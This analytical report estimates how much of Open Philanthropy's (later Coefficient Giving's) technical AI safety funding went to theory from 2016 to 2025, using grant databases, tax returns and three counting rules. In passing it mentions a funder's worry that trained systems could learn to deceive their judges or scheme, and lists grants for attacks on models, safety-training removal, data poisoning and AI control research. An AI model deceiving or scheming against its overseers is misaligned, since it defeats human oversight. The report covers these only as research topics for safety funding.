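The later calls do little for theory. In early 2026 Coefficient Giving was taking applications for work on AI governance, and in February it closed another call on using AI for forecasting and reasoning. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) describes a shift from waiting for good applications to finding people to fund, which had led the organisation to close one of its calls.

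Two large awards from 2026, which a count ending in December 2025 would leave out, came about more directly. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, to scale up what it called "rigorous alignment research". Irving is known for work on AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge. The case for debate draws on complexity theory, but testing it takes experiments, so the grant could well fund both. It is larger than all of the funder's technical safety giving in 2025. Coefficient Giving also approved an initial $10 million to help the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. That is more than three times the Timaeus and Texas awards combined, though some of it may count as capacity building.

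### From ideal agents to trained networks

Before Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in 2017, a reviewer had been impressed by MIRI's work on logical induction. That result is about an idealised reasoner, and proving it doesn't require training a network. Timaeus, by contrast, studies trained networks to explain why they turned out as they did. ARC's 2022 work on explaining what a network computes was already a step in this direction.

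In 2016, the reviewers of MIRI's research had doubted its value most if deep learning soon led to society-transforming AI. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was planning for roughly that possibility, so it makes sense that it mostly wanted theory about deep learning. The 2025 call included topics related to both of MIRI's main interests, the nature of agents and systems that people can understand from the start, but Open Philanthropy set a high bar for both.

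If "theory" means agent foundations, it therefore almost disappears from the grants after MIRI. The Texas award and at least part of the Timaeus award still count as theory under a definition based on proofs, models and arguments. The newer grants are also easier to classify in one respect, because outsiders can test Timaeus's predictions on their own networks, whereas MIRI kept most of its post-2017 programme private.

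But the demand for checks on real networks lowers the narrow count even if the amount of theory stays the same. Suppose a theorist gets $600,000 and spends 10% on experiments to test her assumptions. If the database lists only the grant's title, a cautious coder will call the grant mixed. The narrow count then includes none of the grant and the split count includes $300,000, although she spent $540,000 on theory. If she had spent the whole grant on proofs about ideal agents, as a researcher at MIRI could have done in 2016, all three counts would include the full $600,000.

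## Grants that are missing, late, filed elsewhere or passed on

An estimate of theory's share could be wrong even if every database entry were classified correctly, because Open Philanthropy didn't publish every grant, filed some technical research under labels other than AI, and gave some money to organisations that then chose the final recipients.

### What the funder publishes

Coefficient Giving says its databases contain the "vast majority" of its grants. It rarely leaves a grant out, and does so when publication could put the recipients' safety or privacy at risk or make their work much less effective, especially in politically or legally sensitive settings. It usually adds an entry within a few months of making the grant, but sometimes waits for the recipient to announce it first. It "may also" publish contracts, such as those for research anyone can use, so a study it commissioned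 under contract could be missing even if a similar grant-funded study is listed.

The delay in listing grants makes the totals for recent years too low, as Nadeau pointed out about 2024. If the late grants resemble the others, theory's share will still be about right. A count of 2025 grants done at the end of 2026 should miss few because of the delay.

Coefficient Giving also groups some similar grants into single entries. For example, Open Philanthropy published six prizes from the AI safety category of a hackathon as one $20,000 entry. Grouping lowers the count of grants, but it affects dollar totals by type of research only when the recipients do different kinds of research, as in the bundled entry of April 2022.

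Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy generally published an in-depth write-up of each grant, including its hopes and reservations. When it chose not to, it linked to a page explaining why it sometimes wrote very little, such as the time a write-up took or a recipient's discomfort with what Open Philanthropy wanted to say.

Karnofsky ended that default in a 2016 announcement, partly because the funder's thinking had become too complicated to explain easily. He had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about why AI risk was a good cause for philanthropy, and they gave only a broad outline. Programme officers had also stopped writing one document for both colleagues and the public, so each public write-up now took extra staff time. He worried about controversy too. On AI, for example, he thought some people would see the funder as alarmist and others would see it as obsessed with technology.

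A coder therefore has less information about grants after 2016, and even less after mid-2025, when the short summaries also stopped. As the descriptions get shorter, a cautious coder will classify more grants as mixed, which lowers the narrow count.

### How much the hidden grants could matter

Let u be the fraction of all technical safety dollars that the funder hasn't disclosed, and s be theory's share of the disclosed dollars. The true share is lowest if none of the hidden money paid for theory and highest if all of it did:

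lowest possible share = s(1 − u)

highest possible share = s(1 − u) + u

Suppose theory's share of disclosed funding, s, is 5% and the undisclosed share of all funding, u, is 10%. Of every $100, the funder has disclosed $90, and $4.50 of that paid for theory. None, some or all of the other $10 could have paid for theory, so the true share is between 4.5% and 14.5%.

| Undisclosed fraction (u) | Lowest share | Highest share |
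|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 4.75% | 9.75% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 24.0% |

The gap between the lowest and highest possible share always equals u. When theory's share is small, nearly all of that gap lies above the disclosed figure, so hidden grants could make that figure much too low but only slightly too high.

The top of the range is very unlikely, though. If theory's share of the hidden dollars is h, the true share is s(1 − u) + hu. With u at 10%, even hidden grants that were twice as theoretical as the published ones would only raise the share from 5% to 5.5%. Open Philanthropy's reasons for secrecy also apply more naturally to work such as a campaign for a new law, which can suffer if its opponents learn of it early, than to proofs about neural networks, which rarely have opponents. Most hidden AI grants may well be for policy, in which case they don't belong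 in the technical total. Open Philanthropy could in principle have hidden grants for the stranger kinds of theory for fear of looking alarmist, but it published its grants to MIRI along with its doubts about them.

Coefficient Giving hasn't published a figure for u. "Vast majority" seems to refer to the number of grants, which is a poor guide to the money because a few grants are very large. Open Philanthropy spent about $336 million on AI safety in roughly 200 grants, by one published estimate. If it had also made one unpublished grant as large as the $30 million it gave OpenAI, that grant would be 0.5% of its AI safety grants but 8% of the money.

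Comparing the funder's stated totals with the database would give a rough estimate of u. The funder reported $157 million of technical safety giving in 2025. If a coder found $145 million in the entries, the 8% gap could come from missing grants or from a few grants that the coder called capacity building and the funder called research.

### What tax filings can add

Good Ventures has to list its grants in a public tax return, including any the database omits. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for July 2022 to June 2023 lists $320.9 million in payments, for causes ranging from malaria to chicken welfare. It gives each recipient's name, the amount and a purpose of a few words. Someone could match the AI payments to the database and treat any left over as possible undisclosed grants. Nobody seems to have published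 such a comparison.

Comparing the return with the database would take some care, because the return lists payments by financial year and the database lists awards. For example, the return shows Northeastern University's $562,128 interpretability grant as $281,064 paid and $281,064 still to be paid.

The purposes listed on the return are also a poor guide to the kind of research funded. Two payments are for "alignment theory research", $979,080 to AI Safety Support and $45,344 to Rethink Charity, but they may have been for training, like the MATS grant with "Theory" in its name. The $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, which did mostly theory, is described only as research related to AI alignment. Searching the return for the centre's initials, ARC, also turns up $3 million for ARC Research Institute, a biomedical organisation.

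The return is more helpful with entries that the database combines. It lists $260,499 to the Technion, an Israeli university, for interpretability work on large language models. This is probably the budget of Yonatan Belinkov, who works there and was among the people later added to the April 2022 bundle. The return also lists the AI Fellowship student by student, with payments that year ranging from $10,000 to about $140,000. Someone who knew each student's research could use these amounts to separate the theorists' funding from the rest.

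Even a perfect match would give only a minimum for u, because the money didn't all come from this foundation. The return lists the Open Philanthropy Action Fund as a related organisation but doesn't include its grants. Open Philanthropy itself was a limited liability company, so it didn't have to publish a list like this for any grants it made directly. The return also lists only the five highest-paid contractors, including the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which received $690,000 for "project consulting".

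Tax filings are also slow. Good Ventures signed this one in May 2024, more than ten months after the financial year ended. The latest filing in ProPublica's online collection of the foundation's returns, *Good Ventures Foundation*, is for the year to June 2024, so it doesn't cover 2025. Gifts that other donors made in 2025 might never appear in a Good Ventures return.

### Two amounts for one MIRI grant

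The two published amounts for MIRI's 2020 grant, Open Philanthropy's $7,703,750 and Good Ventures's $6,243,750, differ by exactly $1.46 million.

MIRI said when it announced the grant that about $6.24 million would come from Open Philanthropy's main funders and $1.46 million from a new partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Delo had agreed to give around $5 million a year at first, for Open Philanthropy to allocate to work on the long-term future.

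Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership with Delo after he faced legal charges, and says it never received any money from him. Moskovitz and Tuna paid the whole amount instead.

The right figure for this count is therefore $7,703,750. Good Ventures may not have updated its entry when the partnership fell through, or the couple may have paid the rest through another entity. Using the lower amount would cut MIRI's total for 2016 to 2021 by 10%, from $14.6 million to $13.1 million. The same mistake could affect other entries from around 2020, since Open Philanthropy had told a few grantees that Delo was paying part of their grants.

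### Technical grants under other labels

A coder is most likely to miss technical research in the funder's capacity-building programme, though much of what that programme pays for does belong outside the technical total. For example, Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2024)* records about $318,000 for a course that teaches machine learning engineering to people who want to work on alignment. This grant belongs outside the total because it pays for training, even though the subject is technical.

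The label is less reliable for general support. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave general support to FAR.AI, a mostly experimental research group, under the AI label. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* lists further general support under capacity building. Its summary describes FAR.AI's work as starting and speeding up research agendas, so at least part of the money probably paid for research.

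FAR.AI received at least three other grants that year. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* describes one for events and outreach. Open Philanthropy also supported several alignment projects by independent researchers mentored by Ethan Perez. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* lists the largest grant, which FAR.AI was to pass on to others.

| Grant to FAR.AI in 2024 | Amount | Programme label |
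|---|---|---|
| Regranting | $12,000,000 | AI |
| Alignment research projects | $2,400,000 | AI |
| General support | $2,160,000 | Capacity building |
| Events and outreach | $1,800,000 | Capacity building |

A search by the AI label would find $14.4 million of this and miss about $4.0 million. The outreach grant doesn't belong in a technical count, but the general support probably does. Adding $2.16 million of empirical work to a $46 million total would lower a 5% theory share to 4.8%. The change is small, but a coder who relies on the label will miss other grants in the same way, and most of the technical money missed is probably for experiments, because most technical money is.

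Theory grants can still be filed elsewhere now that Open Philanthropy is called Coefficient Giving. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund for work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, including academic research, research fellowships, career development and community projects. The fund has given more than $400 million, so it is also worth searching for theory grants.

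Copies of the database can also introduce errors. At least one third-party copy lists the $1,557,000 Timaeus award under a broader label than AI. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* places it in the focus area of potential risks from advanced AI, so it counts as an AI grant. Open Philanthropy's listing has the same description but no focus area. A coder who filtered the third-party copy by the AI label would miss one of the few awards in 2025 that clearly involved theory.

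### The National Science Foundation's projects

In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the US National Science Foundation (NSF) $5 million for the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. According to the funder's entry, NSF would regrant the money to research on ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems. Good Ventures' tax return lists the same grant as "general support", so someone who read only the return would have no reason to connect it with AI.

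NSF planned to award $20 million over two rounds under its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. If Open Philanthropy's $5 million was part of that, it paid for a quarter of the programme. The call asked for general principles and allowed researchers to support their safety claims with mathematical proof, but a purely theoretical project would have struggled to qualify. Every proposal needed a plan for testing its methods through simulation, prototypes and use in actual systems, and NSF would return a proposal without review if it lacked one. Projects above $800,000 also had to include experiments on a real system.

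NSF announced 11 projects in the first round, worth $10.9 million. The labels below are based on its short descriptions.

| Universities | Subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Mathematical guarantees for generative AI | Theoretical |
| Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State | Theory, algorithms and experiments for safe reinforcement learning | Mixed |
| Pennsylvania | Mathematical and empirical guarantees for reinforcement learning | Mixed |
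| Pennsylvania and Berkeley | Balancing safety against the need to collect data | Mixed |
| Illinois and South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected changes | Mixed |
| Nebraska and Augusta | Assessing and verifying the safety of autonomous systems | Mixed |
| UCLA and Illinois | Checking AI programs against safety constraints | Mixed |
| Wisconsin | Detecting data unlike the training data | Mixed |
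| Princeton | A safety monitor for robots and self-driving cars | Empirical |
| Virginia Tech and Berkeley | Safe AI for power systems | Empirical |
| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software | Empirical |

Only the Harvard project is plainly theoretical, though its researchers also had to include a plan for testing. The Michigan and first Pennsylvania projects are clearly mixed, because their titles or descriptions mention both kinds of work. The other five mixed labels are judgement calls, because designing an algorithm might involve many proofs or hardly any.

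If the projects were all the same size and Open Philanthropy's money were spread evenly over them, theory's part of the $5 million would be about $0.5 million on the narrow count, $2.0 million on the split count and $3.6 million on the broad count. Classifying the whole grant as one mixed entry would give zero, $2.5 million and $5 million. Looking up the projects narrows the range by about a third.

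This calculation assumes that the second round was similar. NSF doesn't seem to have announced those projects in a single list, but some appear elsewhere. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, on CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems, describes a project from the programme that wasn't among the first 11. Judging by its title, the project combines two ways for a machine to learn, one that uses a model of its surroundings and one that doesn't. That could involve theory, experiments or both.

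It is simplest to include the whole grant, because Open Philanthropy filed all of it under its AI programme. Some coders might instead leave out projects that have little to do with advanced AI, such as work on power grid controllers, which can fail dangerously but not by deceiving their operators.

### FAR.AI's projects

Open Philanthropy's $12 million grant to FAR.AI in June 2024 matters more for the yearly share, because it equals 26% of the $46 million the funder reported for technical safety research that year. If that total includes the grant, labelling the grant mixed instead of empirical would raise the year's broad count by 26 percentage points.

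FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page says it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it has limited capacity to evaluate proposals. It lists four projects:

- Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley is looking for ways to explain the decisions of superhuman AI systems, using games such as chess and Go.
- Wenbo Guo at Santa Barbara is building automated tests that look for inputs that make language models misbehave.
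- Ashwinee Panda at Maryland is developing ways to stop people from removing a model's safety training or getting around it.
- Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich is studying several kinds of attack, including tampering with a model's training data.

All four look empirical. FAR.AI doesn't give their budgets, but even at $1 million each they would account for only a third of the money.

Four projects are weak evidence about the rest. If a quarter of all FAR.AI's projects were theoretical, a random four would include no theory about 32% of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). If half were theoretical, this would happen only 6% of the time. The list therefore makes it unlikely that most of the $12 million went to theory, but $2 million or $3 million easily could have. Since FAR.AI mostly does experiments and relies on nominations, "empirical" is still the best label for the grant. A careful coder would also report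 how the broad count changes if the grant is labeled "mixed".

Smaller sums can reach theorists in a similar way. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures paid $5.87 million for two funds that support work connected with effective altruism. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, gave MIRI $100,000 in 2020. Any theory that the fund paid for with Good Ventures' money would be missing from a count of Open Philanthropy's direct grants to theorists. Finding it would require a list of the fund's grants and a rule for deciding which donor's money paid for each.

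## Theory's share by year under three counting rules

Nobody has published theory's share for each year from 2016 to 2025, so the figures below are this report's calculations from public entries. MIRI's grants count as theoretical and CHAI's as mixed. Any other research grant counts as empirical unless its description or its recipient's usual work suggests theory. OpenAI's $30 million and the flexible university grants of 2017 therefore count as empirical.

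Amounts are in millions of dollars, with the number of database entries in brackets.

| Year | Technical total | Theoretical | Mixed | Narrow | Split | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6.1 | 0.50 (1) | 5.56 (1) | 8.3% | 54.1% | 100% |
| 2017 | 38.9 | 3.75 (1) | 0 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 2018 | | 0 | 0.53 (1) | | | |
| 2019 | 4.9 | 2.65 (1) | 2.02 (3) | 53.9% | 74.4% | 94.9% |
| 2020 | | 7.70 (1) | 0 | | | |
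| 2021 | | 0 | 11.96 (1) | | | |
| 2022 | 36.4 | 1.52 (2) | 14.46 (1) | 4.2% | 24.0% | 43.9% |
| 2023 | 43.4 | 0.08 (1) | 5.00 (1) | 0.2% | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| 2024 | 46.0 | 0 | 0.20 (2) | 0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 2025 (incomplete) | 157.0 | 1.65 (1) | 1.56 (1) | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

The technical totals vary in what they measure. The totals for 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2022 are sums of individual research grants. The 2023 total is Barnes's, which includes field building and leaves out evaluations. The last two totals are Open Philanthropy's own.

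The early shares are probably too high, because any missing grant is more likely to have paid for experiments than for theory. The 2019 total has only five entries. Another $1 million grant for experiments would lower theory's share that year from 53.9% to 44.8% under the narrow count.

The shares for 2018, 2020 and 2021 are blank because only one classified research grant is available for each year, and a share based on one grant would not reflect the funder's other spending. At least one large grant is probably missing, because Redwood Research's 2022 grant has the year in its title, and Open Philanthropy tends to include the year when it has supported an organisation before.

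Someone could fill the blanks by sorting every AI entry from those years. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists the grants made for governance reasons, which would help with the earlier entries. But excluding all of those grants would also remove some borderline research, such as a 2020 study related to methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems.

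From 2023, by contrast, the shares are closer to minimums, because the totals cover all technical grants while the theory columns include only grants that an outsider can recognise as theory. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* has a stretch of 25 entries from about 2025. Twelve look like technical research, and they total $7.0 million if the Texas complexity theory grant is the amount that Good Ventures reports. Theory makes up 23% of that money on the narrow count and 46% on the broad count. The same theory grants are only 1.1% and 2.0% of the funder's $157 million for the whole year.

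The twelve entries account for only 4% of the year's technical money and happen to include both of the clearest theory awards, so theory's true share for 2025 is probably much nearer the lower figures, though how much nearer is unclear. The entries are still incomplete, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* was compiled without a known total for the year's unpublished grants.

In 2024, Open Philanthropy gave about $25 million for AI agent benchmarks and another $14.4 million to FAR.AI in two grants for regranting and alignment projects. If all of that was for empirical work and is part of the $46 million total, at most roughly $6.6 million, or 14%, was left for theoretical or mixed work.

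Theory's 2023 shares would rise if the total excluded field building. Of Barnes's 2022 total, 59% was for technical safety research. If the same proportion held in 2023, theory's share would rise from 11.7% to 20% under the broad count but would still be only 0.3% under the narrow count.

### The grants behind the figures

| Year | Theoretical | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | CHAI |
| 2017 | MIRI | |
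| 2018 | | Ought |
| 2019 | MIRI | Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley; CHAI, directly and through BERI |
| 2020 | MIRI | |
| 2021 | | CHAI |
| 2022 | ARC (two grants) | Alignment projects with deep learning |
| 2023 | Ben Levinstein, University of Illinois | National Science Foundation |
| 2024 | | Samet Oymak, University of Michigan; Jason Lee, Princeton |
| 2025 | University of Texas, complexity theory | Timaeus |

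Open Philanthropy gave Ought, a new research organisation, $525,000 in May 2018. It expected Ought to study deliberation and amplification, and to build tools that use machine learning to help people think. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from several copies of an AI system, each working on an easier part. Developers then train a new system to imitate the whole group, and repeat the process with the new system as the helper. The grant counts as mixed because theory can help show whether small errors grow from one round to the next, but researchers have to test whether people can break real questions into useful parts.

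Steinhardt's grant at Berkeley is mixed for a similar reason. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* lists $1,111,000 over three years for students to work on subjects including robustness, value learning and aggregating preferences. Robustness research usually means attacking trained models and measuring how often they fail, while aggregating preferences has a large mathematical literature. Suppose three people rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives an AI system no consistent ranking to follow. That result can be proved without an experiment, but a student could also spend the grant training models on people's stated preferences.

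CHAI's 2019 funding is split between the mixed and empirical categories. The $705,000 that went through BERI and CHAI's own $200,000 count as mixed, like the centre's main grants. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* records another $250,000 for hiring engineers, which counts as empirical. Open Philanthropy made that grant because it had heard from professors and students that CHAI could make more progress with engineering support.

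The only theoretical grant found for 2023 is also the smallest in the table. Open Philanthropy's *University of Illinois AI Alignment Research* gives the amount as $80,000 and describes the work only as Levinstein's research on AI alignment. Levinstein is a philosopher who has worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, so "theoretical" is a reasonable guess. The $1,433,000 fellowship for philosophers at the Center for AI Safety probably also belongs to 2023. Counting it as theoretical research instead of training would raise that year's narrow count from 0.2% to 3.5%.

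The two 2024 grants are unusual because the funder named both empirical and theoretical work. Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan Scalable Oversight Research* describes $100,000 for "empirical and theoretical research" on scalable oversight and AI control. Scalable oversight means trying to supervise AI systems on tasks people can't easily check, and control means limiting the harm an untrustworthy system can do. Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — Scalable Oversight Research* records the same amount for Lee and says it was one of three grants for this work. If Oymak's was another and the third was also $100,000, the broad count for 2024 would rise from 0.4% to 0.7%.

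Several other grants could be theoretical, but their descriptions are too vague to tell. Open Philanthropy's *Adam Jermyn Independent AI Alignment Research* describes a grant of $19,231 for "independent technical research", an amount too small to affect any period's result. In September 2021 the Université de Montréal received $210,552 for a "Research Project on Artificial Intelligence", according to Good Ventures. A later grant of $2 million supported AI safety research at Mila, a Montreal institute. Its description in Open Philanthropy's listing has no date and doesn't mention theory or experiments. If the grant was mixed and made in 2025, that year's broad count would be 3.3% instead of 2.0%.

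Counting two grants from about 2025 as theoretical would raise the 2025 narrow count from 1.1% to 2.0%. One is $885,000 to the University of Texas for "AI Safety Research", which may or may not be theoretical. The other is $615,000 to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An AI company might use one to show an auditor which model it ran while keeping the model secret. The "proof" is a certificate that a computer produces, so a project to make such audits practical could consist mostly of programming.

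Some theoretical research doesn't belong in the table because it isn't technical AI safety. Open Philanthropy lists $2,296,001 in 2022 for the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for philosophy and economics. That is more than ARC received that year, but the institute studied how to do the most good in general.

AI Impacts is a similar case. It received $100,000 in 2018 to work on strategic questions about AI, and according to Longterm Wiki, the money went through MIRI. A coder who sorted grants by the organisation that received the payment might add this grant to MIRI's theory funding by mistake.

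By November 2018, Open Philanthropy had made a much larger award to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for work on AI risks, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", or broad questions about humanity's future. According to Longterm Wiki, the amount eventually committed was $12,250,810, and the largest parts were for a training programme, biosecurity research and AI governance. The award is therefore not in the table. If a tenth of it paid for theoretical work on AI safety, though, that would be $1.2 million, more than twice the Ought grant.

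### Totals for three periods

The total for the middle period is unknown because the figures for 2020 and 2021 are missing. It must be at least $24.6 million, the amount in grants already classified. Subtracting the research grants of 2016 to 2018 and of 2022 from the $336 million that McAleese estimated for all the funder's AI safety spending gives an upper limit of $254 million. The real total must be well below that, because McAleese's estimate also includes policy and training.

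| Period | Technical total | Theoretical | Mixed | Narrow | Split | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | 45.5 | 4.25 (2) | 6.08 (2) | 9.3% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| 2019–2021 | 24.6 to 254 | 10.36 (2) | 13.97 (4) | 4% to 42% | 7% to 71% | 10% to 99% |
| 2022–2025 | 282.8 | 3.25 (4) | 21.22 (5) | 1.1% | 4.9% | 8.6% |

The number of theoretical grants went up while the dollars went down. The average theoretical grant was $2.1 million in the first period, $5.2 million in the second and $0.8 million in the third. All the theoretical grants in the first two periods went to MIRI. Those in the third went to ARC and two universities.

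The 2022–2025 row depends heavily on 2025, which accounts for more than half of the technical total and has the least complete list of theory grants. Without 2025, theory's share is 1.3% on the narrow count, 9.1% on the split count and 16.9% on the broad count.

### Removing and reclassifying large grants

The table below shows the range from the narrow to the broad count after each change.

| Change | 2016–2018 | 2022–2025 |
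|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% to 22.7% | 1.1% to 8.6% |
| Remove the largest known grant | 27.4% to 66.6% | 1.2% to 3.7% |
| Remove the largest theoretical grant | 1.2% to 15.8% | 0.6% to 8.1% |
| Count CHAI as theoretical | 21.5% to 22.7% | 1.1% to 8.6% |
| Count CHAI as empirical | 9.3% to 10.5% | 1.1% to 8.6% |
| Count MIRI as mixed from 2017 | 1.1% to 22.7% | 1.1% to 8.6% |

The largest grant of 2016–2018 went to OpenAI, so removing it is the same as excluding OpenAI. The largest known entry in 2022–2025 is the April 2022 bundle, which accounts for most of the mixed money.

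Theory's share was higher in 2016–2018 than in 2022–2025 on all three counts, whether or not OpenAI is included and however CHAI is classified. But if MIRI's later grants count as mixed, the two periods tie at 1.1% on the narrow count, though the share is still higher in the earlier period on the other two.

Unrecognised theory grants could also close the gap, but 2022–2025 would need another $23 million of purely theoretical grants to match the 9.3% of 2016–2018 on the narrow count. An equal split of the 2025 call's budget would have given theory $7.6 million, and adding that amount raises theory's share on the narrow count to only 3.8%.

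The fall in the broad count is less certain, because $40 million in unrecognised mixed grants would erase it. That is about what Open Philanthropy planned to spend on the whole 2025 call. Many grants under the call were probably mixed, since it asked theorists to check their work on real networks, but they can't all have been. Some of the 2023 money could have been mixed too.

Theory's share also fell between 2019–2021 and 2022–2025 on all three counts, even if the 2019–2021 total was as high as $254 million. Removing the largest known grant from each period doesn't change this. If CHAI counts as empirical, theory's share on the broad count rises only if the 2019–2021 total was above $133 million. That seems unlikely, because it would average $44 million a year, more than the $36.4 million of research grants in 2022. The classification of MIRI again makes the biggest difference. If its grants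 count as mixed, there are no theoretical grants in 2019–2021, so theory's share on the narrow count rises in 2022–2025.

Whether theory's share rose or fell between the first two periods depends on whether the total includes OpenAI. With OpenAI included, the share rose under all three counting rules if technical grants in 2019–2021 came to less than about $107 million. Without it, the share rose only if those grants came to less than about $37 million. The true total could easily lie between those two figures, in which case the share rose if OpenAI is included and fell if it is not.

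## Does a smaller share mean a lower priority?

On the narrow count, theory's share of technical safety grants fell from about 9% in 2016–2018 to about 1% in 2022–2025. Open Philanthropy may have come to think less of theory, but there are at least five other possible explanations, and several could be true together.

| Explanation | What else should be true if it is right |
|---|---|
| The funder came to value theory less | Staff describe theory as less promising and turn down work they would once have funded |
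| The total grew while theory funding held steady | Theory dollars stay level as the share falls |
| Few strong theorists applied | A good theory proposal gets money quickly when one arrives |
| Too few staff could judge theory | Theory grants pick up once the team grows |
| Other funders took theory on | Theorists have other money before the share falls |
| The field moved to experiments on language models | Researchers who don't depend on this funder move too |

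### A growing total

Theory's share of grants can fall even if its funding isn't cut. If a funder gives theorists $3 million out of $10 million, their share is 30%. If the total grows to $60 million and theorists still get $3 million, their share falls to 5%, though they can do as much research as before.

Open Philanthropy's technical giving averaged $15.2 million a year in 2016–2018, including the OpenAI grant, and $70.7 million a year in 2022–2025. If theory had kept receiving the $1.4 million a year it averaged in the first period, its share would still have dropped from 9.3% to 2.0%. The theory grants that an outsider can identify fell to $0.8 million a year, which lowered the share further, to 1.1%.

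Theory funding may not have fallen in dollars, though. An equal split of the 2025 call's budget would add $7.6 million for theory, bringing its average to $2.7 million a year in 2022–2025, nearly twice the 2016–2018 average. So Open Philanthropy may well have expanded its theory funding, though clearly not as fast as its funding for everything else.

Growth explains less of the change since 2019–2021, when theory grants averaged $3.5 million a year. All of that money went to MIRI, mostly through one large grant whose size a committee set by averaging votes. Later theory grants averaged about three quarters less per year, and even the extra $7.6 million wouldn't quite close the gap. Much of the fall comes from the loss of MIRI as a grantee, which had given up on its largest research programme by the end of 2020.

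The total for 2019–2021 is uncertain, but it can be bounded using an estimate from Ajeya Cotra, who took over technical grantmaking in early 2023. In *New roles on my team* (2023), she estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022, considerably more than in any of the several years before. If those years include 2019, 2020 and 2021, their combined total was below $75 million and theory's share was at least 13.8% on the narrow count. Her definition of technical safety seems to be narrower than the one used for the 2022 entries, which add up to $36.4 million. With that figure as the yearly ceiling, theory's share was at least 9.5%. Either way, if the total includes OpenAI, theory's share probably didn't fall until after the second period.

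### The 2021 call and the move to language models

Open Philanthropy's late 2021 call for alignment proposals was limited to projects that worked with deep learning systems. Its timing fits the fall in theory's share. The call is more direct evidence of a preference than the grants are, because Open Philanthropy wrote it before reading any applications.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* explained the restriction. Its staff were focusing on a future in which people build advanced AI out of large neural networks and train it with rewards based on human judgements. They worried that such a system might learn to deceive the people judging it, or might be scheming. The four research directions were meant to address these failures, so someone who studied idealised reasoners could hardly apply, however good their work was.

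The call left more room for theory in a footnote than in its main text. There, the staff who wrote it suggested that researchers might use a system's internal workings or its training setup to argue that its goals would stay acceptable as it became more capable, and that there might be workable approaches that didn't use human feedback. The first suggestion is close to the work on inductive biases that Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025. So the staff thought some work outside the call could be worthwhile, but they left it out, and for the next three years there was no other broad call for technical research that could have included it.

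The restriction could mean that the funder had changed its mind about theory, or that more experiments were now worth funding. Before there were capable language models, nobody could test whether one deceived its users. The 2021 call pointed applicants to publicly available models and offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger ones. By 2023, most of Cotra's grants had gone to groups that didn't exist before 2021 or to projects that had only become feasible in the previous couple of years. Money for that work would lower theory's share even if every theorist kept their funding.

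Open Philanthropy was also large enough to influence what the field worked on. If it paid for experiments, researchers who needed money had a reason to propose them. AI companies don't need its grants, so their research is a better test of whether the field would have moved towards experiments anyway. Researchers from Timaeus and the UK government's AI Security Institute founded Resolution, an alignment organisation that later received $160 million. When they founded it, they wrote in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that most safety research at the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. They were recruiting for a rival approach, so they had a reason to emphasise the contrast, but their account still suggests that the move to experiments would have happened without Open Philanthropy.

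### The staff who judged proposals

For most of 2023, Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical safety grants. A colleague joined her that October, when the biosecurity and AI governance teams had five people each and the capacity-building team had eight. The people running the programme had also changed several times. Its team of three left in 2021, and Karnofsky then handled the larger grants while another colleague handled the smaller ones. Cotra wrote that she had no time to open application forms or get to know academics who might work on safety, and that more staff could readily double the $25 million a year.

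A staff shortage doesn't necessarily reduce theory's share. Open Philanthropy gave more money to technical safety work in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, with fewer people. A small team can do this by renewing old grants and making large ones to groups it already knows. The shortage would reduce theory's share only if theory were harder to judge than experiments or if its supporters had fewer contacts at the funder.

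Theory is probably harder to judge. In 2016, Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda before Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. At that rate, $25 million of grants would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Nobody would investigate every grant that thoroughly, but a grantmaker working alone has good reason to avoid proposals that need so much investigation.

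Open Philanthropy was willing to hire a theorist. In October 2023 it advertised a senior role for a specialist in one subfield of AI safety, and alignment theory was one of its two examples. An independent alignment researcher commented under *New roles on my team* that he felt helpless at the idea of applying. His view of the problem was close to MIRI's, and he didn't expect Cotra or the funder's leaders to share it, so he thought he would make no difference there. He is one person, but if other theorists reasoned the same way, a team without theorists would have trouble hiring one.

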